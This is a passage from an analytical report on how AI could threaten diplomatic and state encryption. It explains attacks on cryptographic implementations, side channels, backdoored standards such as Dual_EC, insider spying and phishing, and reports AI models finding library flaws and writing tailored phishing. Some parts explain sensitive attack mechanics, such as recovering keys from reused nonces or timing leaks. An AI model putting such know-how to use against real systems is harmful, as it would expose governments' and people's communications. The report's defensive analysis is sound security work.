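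A mathematical discovery gives no comparable signals. An AI can make one within days, as it did with HAWK, on hardware its owner already has. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were discussing their findings with the US government by the summer, have moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Going from private warning to finished replacement would therefore take roughly a year for young software companies with unusual amounts of money, engineers and AI.

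They also had replacements available, because the fear of quantum computers had already led to new standards based on different mathematics. If an AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, governments would have had no standardised replacement except larger keys. A break in ML-KEM would put them in nearly that position for key agreement, since HQC is not ready and the quick fallback is RSA or the larger elliptic curves. A ministry that had already added McEliece or a key delivered by courier to its links could keep sending cables while it decided what to do.

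AI may shorten the migration as well as the warning. It can search old programs for every use of a cipher, then write and test the replacement. OMB's agencies plan to spend their first year or so on that search. But an NCSC (2024) presentation warned that "rushing migration will lead to bad cyber security outcomes", and a hurried update could give a superhuman hacker an easier target than the old cipher.

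State channels would switch ciphers at very different speeds. Phones could switch within days through an ordinary update, once Apple, Google and the makers of messaging apps had written one. An embassy link could also switch in days if its device had spare memory and already contained a second cipher, or in weeks if a courier had to bring a new device. A submarine might have to wait until it returned to port. A satellite whose cipher is fixed in its hardware would keep using it until a replacement satellite reached orbit.

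## Faults in software and leaks from hardware

Step 4 of the argument is that software and hardware carry out the mathematics faithfully. Even if a ministry picks a sound cipher and replaces it in good time, its cables can still be read if the computer running the cipher does something that isn't part of the mathematics.

SIKE failed because the algorithm itself was flawed, so even a perfect implementation was insecure. If a programmer implements a good algorithm incorrectly, the owner can correct the program and keep the algorithm. A correct program can still leak its key if the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions depend on that key. Cryptographers call such a leak a side channel, and the remedy may be different code, different hardware or a shielded room.

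AI found programming mistakes before it found flaws in algorithms. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found errors in several cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption, before it attacked HAWK and AES. Most of the full-strength breaks in July's cipher-breaking benchmark also came from mistakes in the sample code.

### Three mistakes that defeat a sound cipher

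Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a missing check in OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use for encrypted connections. A computer can test that a connection is still open by sending a short piece of data and asking for it back. The request states how long the data is, and OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of about 64,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords, decrypted messages or the server's private key. The attack required only a network connection and left no trace in the server's ordinary logs. The mistake had been in OpenSSL for two years and affected about half a million websites. When Cloudflare set up a vulnerable server and challenged people to steal its key, two of them recovered it from the server's replies within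 a day, without having to break RSA.

A cipher also fails if its keys are predictable. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed a line from OpenSSL's random-number generator because a testing tool had flagged it. After that, keys varied only with a process number, which had at most 32,768 values. A 2,048-bit RSA key from a Debian computer therefore offered about 15 bits of security, and nobody noticed for 20 months.

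Four researchers, including Nadia Heninger and Alex Halderman, found a subtler version of this failure in 2012. They collected public keys from across the internet and looked for pairs of RSA keys that shared a prime. Factoring one large number is hard, but finding a factor shared by two numbers is easy with Euclid's algorithm. For example, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, which gives 7 × 11 and 7 × 13. The researchers obtained the private keys of about 64,000 servers this way, or 0.5% of those they scanned. Most were routers, firewalls and similar devices that had created their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered enough randomness.

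The third mistake exposes the keys that sign messages. To sign a cable with the usual elliptic-curve method, the embassy's device computes

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n),

where h is a number derived from the text, d is the private key, and k is a random number that the device must use only once, known as a nonce. The value r comes from k, and the signature consists of r and s. Anyone who reads the cable knows everything in the equation except d and k, and one equation is not enough to find two unknowns. If the device signs a second cable with the same k, there are two equations, and school algebra gives the private key. In 2010 a group of hackers discovered that Sony had used the same k for every signature on PlayStation 3 software. They calculated Sony's key and could then sign programs of their own.

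Even a slightly predictable k can reveal the private key. In 2024 two researchers in Bochum found that PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, always set the first nine of k's 521 bits to zero when it used the largest standard curve. An attacker could recover the key from about 60 signatures. Newer signature methods avoid the problem by calculating k from the message and the key instead of using a random-number generator.

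None of these failures needed new mathematics. A longer key would not have helped against any of them, either.

### What AI found in cryptographic libraries in 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reported that the model had found flaws in the world's most popular cryptographic libraries. The flaws were in code implementing AES and the protocols that protect web connections and remote logins, and they allowed an attacker to forge certificates or decrypt traffic. The paper gave few details because most of the flaws still had no fix.

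One flaw that has since become public was in Botan, a C++ library. Botan accepted any certificate with the same name as one in its list of trusted certificates, without comparing the two, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*. An attacker could therefore get a forged certificate accepted by copying a trusted name. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Mythos also built a working attack that forged certificates accepted by wolfSSL, which Anthropic says billions of devices use. With a forged certificate, the host government could pose as the ministry and collect the embassy's cables in plaintext. Programmers have fixed both flaws.

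OpenSSL has the fullest public record of flaws. For one widely used version, its *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists more than 60 published between 27 January and 17 November 2026. OpenSSL rated three High, nine Moderate and the rest Low. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security company AISLE's total of 14 flaws for 2025, ten of which OpenSSL published only in January 2026.

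AISLE's AI system found all twelve flaws in the January release. By April, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, it had found 20 over three releases and written the fixes that OpenSSL adopted for ten of them. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, so human reviewers had missed them for more than 25 years. Fort's company sells the system, but OpenSSL's own records credit AISLE's researchers. Those records don't usually describe how a flaw was found, so nobody can say how many of the 60 were found by AI. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic is named on seven of the June flaws. Fort thinks Gaynor probably used Mythos to find an earlier one, published in April.

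The three flaws rated High are the most relevant to a ministry:

| Published | What the flaw allows | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| January | A malicious encrypted message overwrites memory before the recipient's computer checks it | AISLE |
| June | A malicious signed message makes the program use memory it has already released | Calif.io, working with Claude |
| September | A computer sends part of its memory to the other end of the connection | Laurent Gaffie |

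OpenSSL says the January and June flaws might let an attacker take control of a computer that opens encrypted or signed email. The June flaw also affects a version of OpenSSL from 2015, so it went unnoticed for at least 11 years. The September flaw is similar to Heartbleed.

Most of the other flaws only crash a program or matter in unusual settings, but a few defeat encryption more directly. OCB, a method of encrypting with AES, needs a different nonce for every message. Gaynor found that if a program used OCB through a function OpenSSL advises against, the library ignored the nonce the program supplied. The same passage at the same place in two cables would then produce the same ciphertext, and a rival who had captured one message could forge others. OpenSSL (2026) rated the flaw Moderate because few programs use that function and web connections don't use OCB.

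Only two of the listed flaws affected the part of OpenSSL that has passed US government certification, which contains the core mathematics. Gaynor also found one of these two, which could let someone who exchanged messages with a victim recover the victim's long-term Diffie–Hellman key after a few attempts. OpenSSL considered few systems exposed, but it listed custom-built government applications among them.

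Because of another mistake, an OpenSSL server with certain settings could use an older elliptic-curve method instead of the post-quantum method ML-KEM, even though both ends of the connection supported ML-KEM. The connection worked normally, so an administrator who had installed ML-KEM might not notice that a rival could record the traffic and decrypt it later. An OpenSSL developer found the mistake in March.

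Studies from before AI was used to search for flaws had found it uncommon for two people to find the same one. These records include two cases. Four people separately reported that OpenSSL could accept a forged encrypted message, on 12 March, 17 April, 27 May and 28 May. OpenSSL published the correction on 9 June, 89 days after the first report. AISLE and Gaynor both found another flaw, 63 days apart. Two examples don't establish a new rate, but a rival state searching the same code could easily have found either flaw before the correction came out.

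On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

### Timing

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could find a private key by timing the computer that used it. To decrypt a message with RSA, a simple program goes through the private key one bit at a time. It squares a number for every bit and does an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. The time this multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved. An attacker who knows the ciphertexts can predict how the decryption times should vary if the next key bit is 1, and compare the prediction with the measured times.

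The effect of one bit is tiny compared with the other delays in a computer or network. Averaging overcomes this. Suppose a key bit changes the time by δ, and random delays typically shift a single measurement by σ. Random delays are sometimes too long and sometimes too short, so they partly cancel, and the error in an average of N measurements is only σ/√N. For the effect to be five times as large as that error, the attacker needs

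N = 25 × (σ/δ)².

Suppose δ is 10 nanoseconds and the attacker can take 1,000 measurements a second. With invented but plausible noise levels, the attacker's position makes an enormous difference:

| Where the attacker measures | Random delay (σ) | Measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same computer | 100 nanoseconds | 2,500 | 2.5 seconds |
| On the local network | 10 microseconds | 25 million | 7 hours |
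| Across the internet | 1 millisecond | 250 billion | 8 years |

An AI could improve on these figures with better statistics, for example by identifying measurements with unusual delays and giving them less weight, which has the same effect as reducing σ.

Adding random delays is a weak defence, because doubling the noise only multiplies the attacker's work by four. Making the attack a million times harder requires delays a thousand times longer, whereas twenty more key bits make key search a million times harder with almost no extra computation. A better defence is to make δ zero with constant-time code, which performs the same steps and reads the same places in memory whatever the key is. If the running time really doesn't depend on the key, even a superhuman AI can't learn the key from timing measurements, however many it makes.

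Constant-time code is hard to write, and OpenSSL fixed several failures in September 2026. One leaked information about the nonce, k, when a program signed with certain less common elliptic curves. The leak was so small that detecting it would take a very large number of measurements, but leaks about k add up over many signatures, as they did with PuTTY. P-256 and the other main US curves had constant-time code and were unaffected.

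### Power and emissions

Three years after his timing attack, Kocher and two colleagues showed that a chip's power use can reveal its key. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 takes a little current, so the total current depends on the numbers the chip is handling. They recorded many power traces (graphs of current against time) and averaged them to find the small part that depended on the key.

Moving electric charge also produces radio waves. During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that whenever a US Army cipher machine ran, an instrument elsewhere in the laboratory jumped. To persuade the Army that this mattered, Bell's engineers recorded signals for about an hour in a building across the street, 80 feet from a working cipher centre, and recovered roughly 75% of the text. The machine combined messages with a key tape, and the armed forces often used it with one-time tapes.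 Shannon's proof doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that the eavesdropper has only the ciphertext.

Researchers have since found keys in other physical signals. All of these results come from demonstrations in favourable conditions.

| Signal | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of a web server, 2003 | Same local network | RSA key in about two hours |
| High-pitched noise from a laptop, 2013 | Microphone up to 4 metres away | 4,096-bit RSA key within an hour |
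| Changes in a processor's speed, 2022 | Network connection to the server | SIKE key in 36 hours |
| Flicker of a card reader's power light, 2023 | Video camera 16 metres away | 256-bit elliptic-curve key from about an hour of video |

Distance and walls limit these attacks, and greater intelligence can't easily overcome those limits. A good shielded room weakens radio signals by about 100 decibels, which divides their amplitude by 100,000. By the formula above, an attacker outside the room would need ten billion times as many measurements to compensate. A superhuman AI could make better use of a weak recording, but it would still need a sensor close enough to make one. An embassy is unusually exposed because the host government controls the street, the power supply and the neighbouring buildings.

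### Attacks on ML-KEM implementations

ML-KEM is new, so programmers have had little time to learn which parts of it leak. In December 2023, researchers at Cryspen, a cryptographic software company, reported that the official sample program for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, divided a secret number by 3,329 while decrypting. On many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so the time decryption took revealed something about the secret. Other researchers soon found a similar division elsewhere in the code.

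Daniel Bernstein and nine colleagues named the pair KyberSlash and tested them on a Raspberry Pi 2 and a small processor common in embedded devices. They recovered private keys within a few hours using the first division and within minutes using the second. The attacker has to time many decryptions made with the same private key, which noise would make much harder over a network. Programmers fixed the flaw by replacing the division with a multiplication that takes the same time for every input.

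Power measurements are harder to defend against. The main defence is masking, in which the chip splits each secret value into several random shares and works on them separately. With two shares, the chip picks a random number x₁ and calculates x₂ so that x₁ XOR x₂ equals the secret. Either share alone looks random, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both, which compounds the noise. With m shares, the number of traces the attacker needs grows roughly as (σ/δ)^(2m).

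| | Noise 10 times the signal | Noise equal to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100 traces | 1 trace |
| 3 shares | 1 million traces | 1 trace |
| 6 shares | 1 trillion traces | 1 trace |

The table leaves out constant factors, but it shows why masking needs noise. If a chip leaks with little noise, the attacker can read every share and recombine them.

This helps explain a result that news reports presented as AI breaking post-quantum cryptography. In late 2022, Elena Dubrova and three colleagues in Sweden trained neural networks on power traces from a small processor running Kyber with up to six shares. To make training feasible, they copied parts of a network trained to attack fewer shares into the next network. Even with six shares, the networks could recover a single bit of the secret message with a probability above 99%.

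The message has 256 bits, so at 99% accuracy per bit an attacker would expect to get between two and three wrong. There are only about 2.8 million ways to choose three bits out of 256, and a computer can quickly try flipping each combination. The message determines the session key, so the attacker could then decrypt whatever the two ends sent during that session. The researchers had a probe attached to a simple chip with little noise, and could practise on a device whose secrets they knew. They found no weakness in Kyber's mathematics.

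Better methods can also reduce the number of traces an attacker needs. One attack on Saber, a lattice scheme similar to Kyber, had used 61,680 traces to extract a private key from a chip with both masking and shuffling (processing the bits in random order). In 2022 a group that included Dubrova cut this to 4,608 and showed that the approach also worked against Kyber. Human researchers achieved that 13-fold improvement, and an AI that can try thousands of ideas might well reduce the number further.

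With forward secrecy, the embassy's device decrypts only once with each private key, so an attacker can't collect thousands of traces for one key. Attacks that need only a few traces could still recover the message itself. The device would need more masking, a noisier chip or a guarded room to stop those.

### What machine-checked code proves

The most thorough way to deal with programming mistakes is to prove that the code has none. HACL*, a cryptographic library released in 2017 by researchers in France and the United States, comes with computer-checked proofs of its code. Firefox and the Linux kernel use parts of it. EverCrypt, a larger library from 2020, combines HACL* with very fast code written for particular processors. Its developers wrote about 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs to produce about 43,000 lines of C and assembly code.

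The proofs establish three things for every possible input. The program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out mistakes like Heartbleed. Its output always matches a mathematical description of the algorithm. The order of its steps and the places it reads in memory never depend on secret data. Testing can't establish any of this, since even a 32-byte input has 2^256 possible values.

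Even an attacker much cleverer than the people who wrote a proof can't find an exception to it. But each proof rests on assumptions about things outside the program, and a superhuman hacker would start by checking whether those assumptions hold.

The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, is one of those things. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that a popular compiler could undo the precautions in Kyber's sample code. The programmers had avoided any choice that depended on a secret bit, but the compiler put one back in to make the program faster. Purnal recovered a private key in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. Developers can avoid this by proving properties of the final machine instructions instead, as EverCrypt does for its fastest code.

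The processor may not behave as the proof assumes either. The 2022 attack in the table above worked against constant-time code. Modern processors slow down when they use too much power, and how much they use depends on the data, so a program that ran the same number of steps for every secret still took longer for some secrets than for others. An attacker could therefore detect differences in power by timing the program over a network.

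Unverified code used alongside verified code can also fail. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda found that Cryspen's verified library gave wrong results on some Arm processors. The mistake was in a short piece of code that substituted for a missing processor instruction, and the proofs relied on that code being correct.

The specification can be wrong or incomplete too. Researchers had proved the security of the exchange that sets up keys on Wi-Fi networks, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice. The device then reset its nonces, which let the attacker decrypt traffic. The earlier proof was correct, but it didn't describe when a device should install the key. Similarly, a proof about a signature program normally assumes that its random numbers are random, so it would not have caught Debian's mistake.

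The main drawback of proofs has been the labour they require, and AI is reducing it. In 2024 Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, collected about 600,000 lines of code and proofs in F*, the language used to write HACL*, and trained language models to write the missing parts. Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library in Rust, a language that prevents most memory mistakes, and proving parts of it correct in Lean. AI models have since written Lean proofs of major mathematical results, so they should be able to write routine proofs about programs.

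A ministry doesn't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a separate program checks it. People still have to read the theorem and trust the checker, but the checker can be only a few thousand lines long, and two teams can write checkers independently and compare the results.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Carlini and colleagues share Buterin's view that defenders should gain more in the long run, but think attackers may gain more at first. Defenders currently can't confirm and correct flaws as fast as AI finds them. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that people had reviewed 1,752 of Mythos's more serious findings across all kinds of open-source software. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them or close to it. But when Mythos was announced in April, developers had fully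 corrected fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. An attacker can use a single flaw as soon as they get it to work, while a defender has to confirm it, correct it without breaking anything else, and get the correction onto every device.

Publishing a fix for a flaw helps attackers who didn't know about it, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked useful and built working attacks for more than half of them. An embassy device that receives updates by courier every three months would be exposed to such attacks for most of that time, unless it were hard for attackers to reach.

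Keeping the code secret offers little protection. Mythos could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program and find flaws in the original. A rival that obtains one embassy device can therefore study it almost as easily as the ministry can, which is another reason to follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

Both sides can at least afford to search for flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen others. A ministry could pay for that every time it changed its software. As with ciphers, the rival's better AI would still find some flaws that the ministry's AI missed, but the ministry, unlike cryptographers, can remove code until it can prove that most of what is left is correct.

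Removing code can prevent flaws even without proofs. Google's BoringSSL is a smaller library that split off from OpenSSL in 2014. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) reported that the flaws OpenSSL announced in June did not affect BoringSSL. It had removed the code behind the most serious flaw at the start, and other flaws were in features that OpenSSL added later. More than a fifth of OpenSSL's listed flaws in 2026 were in its support for QUIC, a fast connection method that it introduced only in 2023. If programmers keep adding features at this rate, AI may remove the mistakes of the 1990s and still have many newer ones to find.

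Extra layers of defence also vary in how well they withstand AI. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between measures that make an attack impossible and those that only make it tedious, which an AI can get through by working quickly and in parallel. Mythos found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but Linux's other defences stopped it from turning any of them into a working attack. This is mild reassurance at best, because on a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181.

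Isolation removes many of these opportunities. If the embassy's cipher device has no connection except the encrypted line, a rival can't run a program on it to take precise timings, and can attack its software only through the few kinds of message it accepts. The device should check each message's authentication tag before doing anything else with the message, and discard it if the tag is wrong. The January flaw in OpenSSL was dangerous because the program processed part of a message before checking the tag.

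State channels therefore differ greatly in how well they meet step 4. A ministry could build a device that only encrypts text and runs a few tens of thousands of lines of verified code, and keep it in a shielded room. A superhuman hacker would have few places to look for a mistake, though a supplier could still have planted a weakness in the chip. An official's phone, by contrast, runs tens of millions of lines of code from many companies and opens messages, pictures and web pages from strangers all day.

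## Keys, suppliers, insiders and devices

Even a verified program in a shielded room needs a key, which somebody has to make, carry and protect. Step 5 of the argument is that only the people meant to have the keys and plaintext get them. States were stealing each other's keys long before AI, and their methods are well documented, so we can see which parts a superhuman AI would make easier.

### The life of a key

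Suppose the embassy uses a new 256-bit key each day, and a courier brings a month's supply at a time.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A machine at the ministry produces random bits | The machine's maker, or whoever wrote the standard it follows |
| Distribution | A courier carries the keys abroad | The courier, or someone who gets into the bag |
| Storage | The keys wait in a safe or a chip | A cipher clerk, a cleaner or a hacker |
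| Use | The device holds the key and the plaintext in its memory | Anyone who controls the device or sees the screen |
| Destruction | A clerk erases every copy | Anyone who finds a forgotten backup |

Short keys are easy to steal. A year of daily keys is less than 12 kilobytes, about as much as a long email, and decrypts every cable an embassy sent that year. One-time pads used to be much harder to copy, because the thief needs a bit of pad for every bit of text. A spy with a film camera could not have copied a year's worth, but it now fits on a memory card.

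### Crypto AG

Governments without their own cipher industry have usually bought machines from abroad, and for decades many chose the Swiss company Crypto AG. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became its joint owners. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, confirms that the company exported "weak" machines, whose encryption its owners could break with a realistic amount of work.

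*How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020) reports that more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, but the Soviet Union and China never did. The customers also paid for the operation, since the US and German agencies shared the company's profits. *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (National Security Archive, 2020) reports that the South American dictatorships that jointly hunted their opponents in the 1970s also used the devices.

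Iran grew suspicious in 1992 and held one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for most of a year, though he knew nothing. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Swiss police tried to find out who owned it in 1994 and 1995 but gave up. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 but didn't tell the country's political leaders. The public got proof only in February 2020, after journalists obtained an internal history that the American services had written.

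The Swiss service also collected technical details of the weak machines so that it could break their encryption itself. Anyone who learns how a planted weakness works can therefore use it, including a rival's AI that takes a machine apart.

A superhuman AI could have helped design a weakness that customers' experts would miss, though it would not have helped much with buying the company, which took money, lawyers and discretion. The customers could use AI to look for such weaknesses too, but they would need full access to the design. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation assumes that Swiss authorities never received weak machines, partly because they could inspect the designs and sometimes influence them. It concludes that buying encryption from foreign suppliers is irresponsible. Avoiding foreign suppliers is expensive for a small country, and almost no country can make all of its own chips.

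### Dual_EC and Juniper

If a state weakens a standard, suppliers will build the weakness into their products themselves. Dual_EC was a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST made a US standard. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the digits of sQ (Q added to itself s times), and gets its next secret from sP. Whoever picked Q could have arranged that P = dQ for some number d known only to them. Multiplying the output by d then gives

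d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret and so everything the generator will produce from then on, including keys.

Suppose the points were ordinary numbers, with Q = 5, P = 15 and s = 4. The output is 4 × 5 = 20, and multiplying it by d = 3 gives 60, which is also 4 × 15. Anyone can find this d by dividing 15 by 5. On the curve, finding d means solving the same hard problem that protects elliptic-curve keys, so only the person who chose the points can use the weakness.

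Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. Juniper Networks, whose NetScreen devices encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites, adopted Dual_EC the next year anyway. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the Pentagon had required Dual_EC for some contracts. Juniper chose its own Q and said that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone saw it.

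Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that a programming mistake stopped the second generator from ever running. The release that introduced Dual_EC had also lengthened the random number that a device sends openly at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker who knew d would have had to guess the other 96 bits of the point with the shorter number, but only 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, with the longer one. The researchers put their own Q into a real device and decrypted a connection just by listening to it.

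In 2012 hackers broke into the server where Juniper prepared new versions of its software and replaced Q with a value of their own. Bloomberg identifies them as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper noticed a break-in that year but thought the hackers wanted trade secrets, and it found the altered number only in 2015, during a code review. It told customers that they had no way to know whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. If the NSA did plant the original weakness, as documents leaked by Snowden suggest, a rival was able to take it over by changing one number.

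AI would help both sides in a case like this. A superhuman hacker could get into such a server sooner and would immediately see which number to change. But an AI that compared each new version with the last could flag an unexplained change to Q within seconds, while Juniper's staff took three years to notice it.

AI also makes it easier to carry out attacks that take years of patient work. In 2024 an engineer investigating a half-second delay in logins discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. A volunteer using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions before planting it. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. A rival's AI could pose as thousands of such volunteers across different projects, since the work doesn't require anyone to appear in person.

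### John Walker

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington. He brought the next month's settings for an American cipher machine, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). He sold keys and other secrets for the next 17 years, and FBI Studies (2015) puts his total pay at about a million dollars. After he left the Navy in 1976, he passed on material from a friend, Jerry Whitworth, and later from his own brother and son.

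In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7, the most widely used US cipher machine, on board. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the armed services weren't greatly alarmed because they assumed the machine was useless without its key lists. The assumption was sound by Kerckhoffs's principle, but Walker had started selling KW-7 key lists that same month. A KGB officer who defected in 1985 said Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

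*Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) compares the US Navy's confidence in its ciphers with Germany's faith in Enigma. Soviet ships kept turning up in the right places to watch American exercises. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, sometimes wondered whether the Soviets were reading US messages, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk, and replacing every cipher system in the fleet would have been enormously expensive.

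Walker's ex-wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no action. A month later, a supervisor noticed the report during a routine check of inactive files and forwarded it to the Norfolk office, which led to Walker's arrest in May 1985.

Walker approached the KGB himself, but a rival with superhuman AI could search for people like him. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the background-check records of 21.5 million people. Such records cover debts, drinking and foreign contacts. An AI could use them to pick out the cipher clerks most likely to accept an offer, then write a different approach to each. An AI could also have read everything Walker delivered as soon as the KGB received it.

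A superhuman AI would not have sped up most of Walker's operation. He had to carry papers past guards, photograph them and leave the film at the roadside. The KGB limited him to about two deliveries a year and refused his offers of more, because each delivery gave the FBI a chance to catch him.

### The key stolen from Microsoft

Anyone who logs in to Microsoft's email service receives a token, a short signed statement of who they are. The mail server releases messages to whoever presents a valid token, so a thief who has the signing key can forge tokens in anyone's name and read their existing mail. This makes the key far more useful to a spy than one that signs cables, because a forged cable works only if someone believes it.

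The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, describes how a Chinese group called Storm-0558 used such a key in May and June 2023. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador in Beijing. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and its targets included staff preparing the secretary of state's visit to China.

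The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But after a manual key change caused a major outage that year, the company stopped replacing keys of this type, and it had no alarm to warn staff about old ones. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail system checked tokens let it open government mailboxes as well.

The State Department discovered the theft because it had paid extra for a premium licence that included a log of which messages users opened, and had written its own rule, named Big Yellow Taxi, to flag odd patterns. Staff investigated the alerts even though they could have been another false alarm. Customers without the premium licence had no such log.

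Microsoft considered 46 explanations, including that the attacker had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. When the inquiry ended nine months later, the company still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. A state that finds forged signatures may therefore be unable to tell whether its rival stole the key or calculated it. The right response depends on which happened, because replacing the key with another of the same type would stop a rival that had stolen it, but not one that could calculate the new key too.

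This attack took place entirely over a network, so a superhuman AI could have done all of it. Microsoft thinks the group may have found the flaw in the token check by trial and error, which an AI can do much faster. An AI might also have predicted what a rule like Big Yellow Taxi would flag, and downloaded the mail more slowly.

### Messages on officials' phones

In March 2025 Mike Waltz, the US national security adviser, set up a Signal group to discuss air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*. On 15 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the timetable half an hour before the first aircraft were due to take off and two hours before the first strike. Goldberg revealed the leak nine days later. Signal's encryption worked perfectly, but Goldberg received the plan because he was a member of the group. No attacker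 was involved, so AI would have made no difference.

A few weeks later a photograph showed Waltz using a modified version of Signal made by TeleMessage. To satisfy record-keeping rules, the app kept copies of messages in an archive, an extra endpoint that the people in the conversation could not see. A hacker soon got into the company's server and found some of the copies in readable form. Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the leaked data.

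Russian intelligence has since routinely targeted Signal users, mostly by phishing (tricking people into handing over a code or password). *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) describes messages sent to German politicians, officials and journalists from a profile called "Signal Support". The messages warned that the user's account was at risk and asked for a code and PIN, which the attackers could use to take over the account and read new messages. One victim was Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of the BND. By January the attackers had written to almost 14,000 accounts, according to *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026).

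In June the FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were now seeking the recovery keys for Signal's backups (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*). A stolen recovery key is worse than a stolen account because it gives access to the whole message history (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users*). The Dutch intelligence services confirmed the method within days, and *Russian hackers use phishing to get access to message backups* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the exposed data includes photos and documents.

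The latest campaign began in mid-October 2026. InternetUA's *Пов’язані з ФСБ хакери атакують акаунти європейських журналістів і політиків* (2026), summarising an investigation by *Le Monde*, says the hackers used hijacked accounts to send the owners' friends and colleagues fake invitations to video calls. The investigative journalist Christo Grozev received one that seemed to come from a German colleague he had known for years. Bad English and scraps of Russian on the login page showed that it was fake, and another target spotted a typing error in the sender's name. At least one attack succeeded, against the head of a cybersecurity company.

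An AI would not make those mistakes. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click, while messages that an AI had researched and written for each person got 54%, the same as those by human experts. Sending 14,000 tailored messages used to require a large staff but now takes only computing time. AI has probably already made phishing easier to a greater degree than any other way of getting at official messages.

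An attacker who uses spyware may not need to deceive anyone. WhatsApp said in January 2025 that customers of the spyware company Paragon had targeted about 90 of its users with a file that infected a phone without the user tapping anything. Spyware reads messages on the screen after the app has decrypted them. It depends on the kind of software flaws that AI now finds in large numbers.

### Salt Typhoon

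An ordinary mobile call is encrypted only between the phone and the mast, so the phone company can listen to it. Since 1994 US law has required phone companies to be able to copy a customer's calls when a court orders it. A hacker who gets into the system that does this can use it to copy calls too.

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, according to Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026). The press revealed its campaign in October 2024. A month later, the FBI and CISA confirmed that Chinese hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the campaign affected hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon.

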